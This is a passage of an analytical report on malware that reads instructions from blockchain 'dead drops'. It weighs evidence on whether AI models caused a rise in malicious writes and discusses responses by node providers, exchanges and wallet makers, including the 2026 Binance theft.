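Adoption by state groups fits the published figures best, since these groups probably made most of the extra writes. UNC5342 had also started using the method by February 2025, before the release of the models that Chainalysis blames. North Korean activity seems to have become very large. In March 2026 Trend Micro found more than 750 infected code projects in the Void Dokkaebi campaign, some belonging to established organisations such as the database company DataStax. This suggests an operation with plenty of staff or automation, although the number of infected projects is not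 a count of writes.

A state group could have decided to use blockchains for its own reasons and then used AI to automate the work and expand it, in which case both explanations would be partly right. To separate them, analysts would have to know whether the group's output grew because it hired more people, found a cheaper chain or got more work out of the people it had.

Rented services like the one on Polygon could explain some of the growth among criminals. Renting lowers the technical barrier, as AI is supposed to, so an increase in unskilled attackers would fit either explanation. The attackers' code should be more varied if AI caused the growth, because people working separately with AI models would produce many different programs, while customers of one service would share its software.

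The effect of publicity is harder to judge. Criminals also read the security press, where articles such as Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use EtherHiding to Steal Crypto* brought Google's October 2025 reports to a wide audience. That article has a section on the method's "pros for hackers". But Guardio had described the method publicly two years earlier, yet the average was still about two writes a day before the middle of 2025. The Google reports also can't explain any growth before October. Monthly figures would show whether the count jumped in the summer or in the autumn.

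Better detection probably explains only part of the rise. Chainalysis's revisions to its estimates of illicit payments give a rough idea of how large a correction might be. It wrote in its 2025 crime report that its yearly estimates had grown by an average of 25% by the following year's report. If the earlier rate of 2.06 writes a day also had to be raised by 25%, it would become about 2.6, and the rise to 11.1 would be about 330%. A correction of 90%, as large as the one to Chainalysis's 2023 total, would still leave a rise of roughly 180%. The correction to writes could be larger, but it would have to be about 440% to remove the increase altogether.

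### Two studies of attackers and AI

Journalists and security firms often cite two larger studies in arguments about AI and cybercrime. One is Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), which examined 405 AI-linked malware samples from the company's analysis system, the malware-sharing service VirusTotal and published research. It found only 12 of them, or 3%, on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware using an AI company's name.

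The study helps correct alarming counts of AI malware, but 3% is a poor estimate of how often AI-written malware succeeds. The researchers included anything with an AI connection, even programs for secretly mining cryptocurrency that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. The 12 samples that reached customers also varied in their connection to AI. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe AI partly wrote. Unit 42 included another because it arrived alongside lures that used AI brands. Another was a fake recipe application that appeared in more than 50 organisations, so counting samples doesn't measure how far they spread.

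The dates are a bigger obstacle to using the study against Chainalysis. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but its data from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, ending about when the models that Chainalysis blames were appearing. The study can't show whether those models made attackers more successful, and samples created after June 2025 could not appear in the customer data.

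Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at the same company's Unit 42, expressed a similar view in a more recent interview, published after February 2026. He thought that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences, though the first signs of adoption were emerging. This is an expert's judgement about attacks in general and is not based on a measurement of blockchain use.

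In the other study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and found that 560 users (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move through a network they had already broken into.

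Anthropic also scored how dangerous the users were, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The least skilled users averaged about 16 different techniques, not far below the most skilled, who averaged about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do technical work for people who could not do it themselves, a capability that Chainalysis's explanation depends on.

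But the accounts all belonged to users of Claude, a commercial model with safeguards, so they are not evidence that Chinese open-weight models caused the rise. If anything, they weaken that part of the argument, because hundreds of attackers were getting help from a closed model during the same months. Anthropic also included only banned accounts for which it had enough detail, so the rising share of dangerous users among the 832 could partly reflect changes in whom it caught or which cases it could document.

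Records from one AI company give only a partial view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that banned attackers increasingly seemed to use several models, and that they were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Anthropic (2026) published newer cases a week before the Chainalysis report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarized part of them under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". This pattern would fit blockchain dead drops, an old technique that attackers now use more often, but it would fit many other techniques equally well.

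Unit 42 did not check how many of its 405 samples read anything from a blockchain, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 832 users asked for help with a blockchain. So neither study can confirm or refute an explanation of why malicious writes increased. Together they make it reasonable to assume that some of the people behind the writes used AI for something.

### Evidence that would settle it

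The most direct evidence would come from the malware that reads the blockchain entries. Analysts could look for signs of AI authorship in samples from before and after mid-2025. Arctic Wolf lists several such signs, including comments written like a tutorial, emoji, and source references left over from a model's web search. The references are especially useful because their form is characteristic of DeepSeek.

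Most signs of AI use are weaker. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that researchers suspected AI had written a script used in a North Korean campaign against software developers. They pointed to its comments and phrasing, but many models and some people write in that style. Even if researchers confirmed that AI wrote the script, that would not show whether the model was Chinese or American, or whether the attackers downloaded it or rented access to it.

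Finished malware may also contain no signs of AI use. Check Point Research at first thought a team had spent months building VoidLink, an attack program for Linux computers. Nothing in the malware suggested otherwise, but files the developer accidentally exposed showed that one person had directed a commercial AI tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, which produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Skilled groups, which probably include the state teams behind much of the rise, are the least likely to leave obvious traces. Only about 1.4% of Arctic Wolf's files (some 310) were linked to known attackers of any kind, though that low share may partly reflect how the firm found its files.

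A good study would also need a comparison group. AI is now widely used in programming, so analysts should expect more AI-written malware after mid-2025 whether or not it uses a blockchain. If, for example, the share of malware with signs of AI rose from 10% before the models' launch to 40% afterwards, both in malware that reads from blockchains and in malware that relies on ordinary servers, AI would have changed how attackers write malware but wouldn't explain why they turned to blockchains. A much larger increase in the blockchain group would support Chainalysis, particularly if it was concentrated among operators who had never used the technique.

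Chainalysis could also break down its count by operator and month. If most of the extra writes came from groups that were already using blockchains in early 2025, AI can't have introduced those groups to the method, though it may have helped them use it more. A link to AI would be much harder to dismiss if dozens of new operators appeared within weeks of a particular model's release.

The strongest evidence would be a record of the work itself, such as a seized computer or another developer's exposed files. Such a record could show which model the attacker used, what they asked it to do and when. It might also show whether the attacker had tried and failed to build a blockchain dead drop without AI.

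## What it means for the crypto industry

Whether or not AI caused the rise, crypto companies have to deal with attackers who want their coins, and some also run services through which malware reads its instructions. Binance has faced both problems. Hackers stole billions of dollars from the exchange in October 2026, and a year earlier Magee and colleagues had reported that UNC5142's code typically read BNB Smart Chain through a public node at a Binance web address.

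### Why attackers pursue developers and coin holders

A bank may delay or reverse a transfer that a thief makes with a stolen password. Most cryptocurrency has no such safeguard. Anyone who has a wallet's secret key can send its coins away, and normally nobody can cancel the payment once the network has accepted it. A private laptop is therefore worth attacking if it holds a wallet. The UNC5342 malware that Kojusner and colleagues examined searched for MetaMask and Phantom, two popular wallet programs.

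Developers are more valuable targets because their computers can give attackers access to other people's money. A programmer at an exchange may be able to change the software that prepares payments, or may hold one of the keys that approve them. Some developers also own coins, so one fake job interview can give the attackers access to both a personal wallet and the employer's systems.

TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) shows how valuable that access is. In the first half of 2026, attacks on companies' infrastructure and operations, mostly through stolen keys, accounted for about 15% of crypto hacks but about 76% of the money stolen. TRM advises firms to keep keys in dedicated hardware and to require several people to approve large transfers. Both measures limit what malware on one machine can steal, however it gets its instructions.

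Requiring several people to approve a transaction is less effective if attackers can deceive them. According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), the security firm Blockaid found that attackers had used approaches on LinkedIn to compromise signers in two of the four largest thefts of the first half of 2026. Blockaid saw "no structural reason for it to stop".

### The count of 207 hacks

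TRM Labs counted 207 crypto hacks in the first half of 2026, up 149% from 83 a year earlier and the most it has recorded in any six months. Losses fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million over the same period, mainly because no hack was as large as the Bybit theft of February 2025.

Half of the hacks cost about $219,000 or less. Two thefts in April 2026, from the crypto platforms Drift and KelpDAO, accounted for about $577 million, or 59% of the total. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that these thefts set off an investor exodus from one major platform and caused another to fail. TRM attributes both thefts to North Korea.

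Blockaid's separate count for 2026 is close to TRM's, at 212 incidents and $1.1 billion, according to Unchained (2026). The two firms differ much more on 2025. Blockaid says the half-year had 3.4 times as many incidents as all of 2025, which implies about 62 that year, whereas TRM counted nearly 150. Both found a record number of hacks, but the size of the increase depends on which firm's 2025 count is used. A third firm, Immunefi, published the same 207 incidents and $972 million as TRM. The exact match suggests shared data, so Immunefi's figures add little confirmation.

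There is no public estimate of what share of these hacks, or of the losses, is linked to blockchain dead drops. The Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted cites the 207 hacks and the 440% rise in malicious writes within a few paragraphs of each other, as evidence of a wider boom in cybercrime, so readers could easily conclude that one explains the other.

TRM classes 125 of the 207 hacks, or 60%, as smart contract exploits, in which a thief takes advantage of flaws in a program that handles money. A thief can often do this without infecting anyone's computer with malware. About 31 hacks fall into the infrastructure category, which are more likely to start with malware on an employee's computer. TRM doesn't say how many of those involved malware, or how that malware received instructions.

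The count may also miss much of the harm that dead drops help cause, because it leaves out phishing, fraud and other thefts that begin by deceiving people. If a job applicant runs a coding test that contains malware and loses $20,000 from a personal wallet, TRM's total may not include the loss. So even a complete study of the 207 cases would not show how much money this kind of malware steals.

### The Binance theft

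Thieves stole $6.34 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, by the company's count, more than six times what TRM recorded for the first half of the year. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, based on how the coins moved in the following hours. The FBI blamed the same group, and North Korea denied any role.

The method used in the Binance theft resembles UNC5342's. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers contacted a software engineer about a fake job and had the engineer download a malicious coding assignment. However, no published account appears to connect the theft with blockchain dead drops, and Binance's findings, as Greig describes them, do not include how the malware received its instructions. The groups also have separate labels, as *FBI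 Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026) gives UNC4899 as another name for TraderTraitor. Several North Korean operations use fake interviews, so their use here is not evidence that the attackers directed their malware through a blockchain.

### Requests to node providers

Node providers and data services are the companies most likely to face new demands, because they can refuse to deliver a malicious contract's contents while continuing to serve everyone else. There is a strong case for asking them to do this when researchers find a contract whose only known use is to direct malware. Blocking it doesn't harm honest customers, and it could protect victims who don't know their machines are infected.

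Providers might also have to check their customers more carefully. Kojusner and colleagues found that one service's free developer plan, despite its strict usage limits, was enough for UNC5342's needs. Requiring every user to prove their identity would make such plans harder to abuse, but it would also burden the students, hobbyists and small firms who use them to try a service before paying for it.

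Supporters of open access object that a provider which builds a system to filter malware could use it to filter anything else. A government could ask it to hide a contract that collects donations for a banned opposition party, and the provider could no longer say it has no way to do so. Mistakes are a more everyday danger. If a provider wrongly flagged a contract that a lending service depends on, customers might be unable to see their balances or repay a loan on time.

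Blocking entire accounts would be especially clumsy in some of the known cases. A provider that refused all requests about the Satoshi Nakamoto address, which the suspected Iranian operators used, would hide a well-known part of Bitcoin's history. Flagging only the malicious transactions would do less damage.

Providers could meet much of the objection with a narrow rule: require technical evidence for each entry they block, publish the list and let the owner of a blocked contract appeal. They would still have to decide whose evidence to trust, and a week-long appeal is little help to a business that has stopped working. The only documented response from providers so far is a mixed one, which Google received in 2025. Google didn't name the companies, so customers can't tell which of them deal with abuse reports.

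### Screening the wallets that pay

Exchanges already check withdrawals for links to crime, so they may also have to look for customers who fund dead drops. The argument for asking them is that their records may identify the person behind a wallet. The search would be hard. For example, UNC5142's two main wallets had received money through a wallet associated with the exchange OKX.

The small amounts make early detection very difficult. According to Magee and colleagues, the first wallet started with about $66 and the second with about $152. An exchange that investigated every withdrawal of that size would almost always be investigating ordinary customers. The first wallet also probably had no bad reputation when the first coins arrived, because the operators funded it on 24 November 2024, the same day they created its contracts.

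Screening would have been more likely to catch later payments. The same wallet received more money several times over the following months. Once a researcher had flagged the wallet, an exchange could have refused a direct withdrawal to it and kept the customer's details for the police. But the operators could have kept making updates with the coins already in the wallet, since each update cost so little.

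TRM Labs recommends that exchanges trace money through several intermediate wallets, because thieves rarely send stolen coins straight to an exchange. Tracing fee payments this way would quickly include people with no part in the crime. If each wallet had dealt with ten others, an exchange looking three steps from a flagged wallet would find about 1,000 wallets. Opponents of such screening can reasonably argue that customers should not lose access to their money because they are indirectly linked to a stranger's payment.

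TRM also runs the Beacon Network, where more than 70 members, including leading exchanges, share attackers' wallet addresses. The network exists to stop stolen funds, and TRM does not mention dead drops when describing it. Members could probably also use it to share the addresses of wallets that pay for malicious writes, but they would have to agree on how much evidence they need before adding an address.

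### Why freezing money raises expectations

The response to the Binance theft may lead politicians to expect the industry to delete malicious code from public blockchains, even a few lines of which it can't remove. Funds began leaving the exchange at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time, and Chainalysis reports that the first freezes started by 5:14 p.m. Binance and other companies eventually froze about $2.85 billion.

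Those freezes worked on stablecoins, which are digital coins meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The companies that issue USDT and USDC can freeze those coins in anyone's wallet, but not bitcoin or ether. In about 20 minutes, the thieves swapped $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million. They gave up $40 million, or 12%, apparently to get coins that no issuer could freeze.

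Attackers normally pay for malicious writes in a blockchain's own coin, such as ether or BNB, not in stablecoins. Even if a company froze the wallet that paid, infected machines could still read the stored data. Binance's fast response is a reason to expect exchanges and issuers to answer urgent reports within the hour, but not to erase data.

### Wallet makers and blockchain organisations

Wallet makers could warn users about flagged contracts or refuse to sign transactions that involve them. This might protect someone about to use a dangerous contract by mistake, but it would do little against the operators of a dead drop, who can write their own software or use a wallet without such checks. Open-access supporters would also argue that a wallet should carry out its owner's instructions, and that a company able to veto payments starts to resemble a bank.

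It would be more useful to ask the industry to make a compromised computer less valuable to attackers. If the key never leaves a separate device and the owner must approve each payment on that device's screen, malware that steals a password cannot simply empty the wallet. The owner has to buy the device and still read the screen carefully. This protection doesn't restrict what anyone can read from or write to a blockchain, so the open-access objection hardly applies.

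The organisations that develop blockchain software may have to provide a contact for abuse reports and distribute a shared list of malicious entries. Researchers would then not have to approach each node provider separately, and small providers could use the list without hiring their own analysts. But it would give one organisation great influence over a network that users chose partly because nobody is in charge of it. Using the list could remain voluntary, but providers might struggle to explain to a victim why they had ignored an official warning.

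It is unclear how wallet makers and these organisations have responded to dead drops. Neither Kojusner and colleagues nor Claims Journal reports any statement from them, or any action by a regulator or court. That is weak evidence of inaction, because companies often deal with abuse reports privately and investigators may have reasons to keep quiet.

An American court decision is indirectly relevant to what governments can demand. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. The sanctions law covers property, and the judges reasoned that nobody could own or control those contracts. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

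Attackers can change the data in many dead drops, whereas nobody could change the Tornado Cash contracts at issue in the ruling, and that difference could matter to a court. UNC5142, for example, could change the data in its contracts that directed the malware. The ruling also concerned only one sanctions law. It did not decide whether a node provider may refuse to serve a contract, or whether another law could require it to refuse.

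### The market for monitoring

The September report is also a sales opportunity for firms that monitor blockchains, which were already looking for customers well beyond the crypto industry. Six months earlier, TRM Labs' *Hidden Signals on the Blockchain* (2026) had warned Britain's national security agencies that "If you're not monitoring blockchain activity, you're missing critical signals". That document is mainly about stolen and sanctioned money, but dead drops give the same firms a reason to approach corporate security teams that have never dealt with cryptocurrency. No published sales figures show whether those teams are buying.

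The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) describes these firms as "both watchdogs and boosters of the crypto industry". Police and lawmakers rely on their findings, while crypto companies, some of them associated with large-scale crime, pay for their services.

A dispute in late 2025 showed how this can confuse outsiders. Binance cited data from Chainalysis and TRM to claim a steep fall in illicit money on its platform. Chainalysis said it had not done the analysis and the data seemed to leave out some kinds of crime. TRM said its own figure, 0.016% of Binance's transaction volume in June 2025, excluded money stolen in hacks. Binance replied that it had been open about doing the analysis itself and that other categories needed different methods.

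Figures of this kind measure the value of payments, so they would be useless for judging an exchange's exposure to dead drops, even if they covered every category of crime. A wallet that starts with $66 barely changes a large exchange's total. To judge that exposure, an exchange would need to count the flagged wallets it had funded, however small the payments.

A company outside crypto needs something simpler, a current list of malicious contracts and accounts and the servers they lead to. Google published many of these details in its 2025 reports for anyone to use. A paid service is worth the money only if it finds new threats sooner or checks them more carefully. A buyer could test its speed by asking the vendor for past cases and comparing the date it flagged each one with the date of the first public report.

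### Companies that block blockchain traffic

Some employers may decide that the cheapest protection is to block blockchain services on their networks. Raghuprasad advises companies to treat blockchain infrastructure as an active channel for threats. That means watching it closely, but a cautious manager with no use for crypto could take the advice as a reason to block it.

Blocking a blockchain node provider may be sensible for one office, but the commercial effect on the crypto industry grows with each company that does it. Suppose a business wants to accept stablecoins from corporate customers, but a third of them block the node provider that its payment page uses, so the page doesn't load for their staff. The business would probably blame the provider and move to another, or give up on stablecoins. No public figures show how many companies have imposed such blocks, so the lost business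 is a risk that can't yet be measured.

The risk of being put on corporate blocklists gives node providers a commercial reason to answer abuse reports. If a provider ignores researchers, companies may block it, which would cut off its paying customers along with the malware. Email companies have faced similar pressure for years, since other networks may reject all mail from a host that tolerates spammers, including messages from its honest customers. A node provider known for quickly refusing to serve malicious contracts could ask security teams not to block it.
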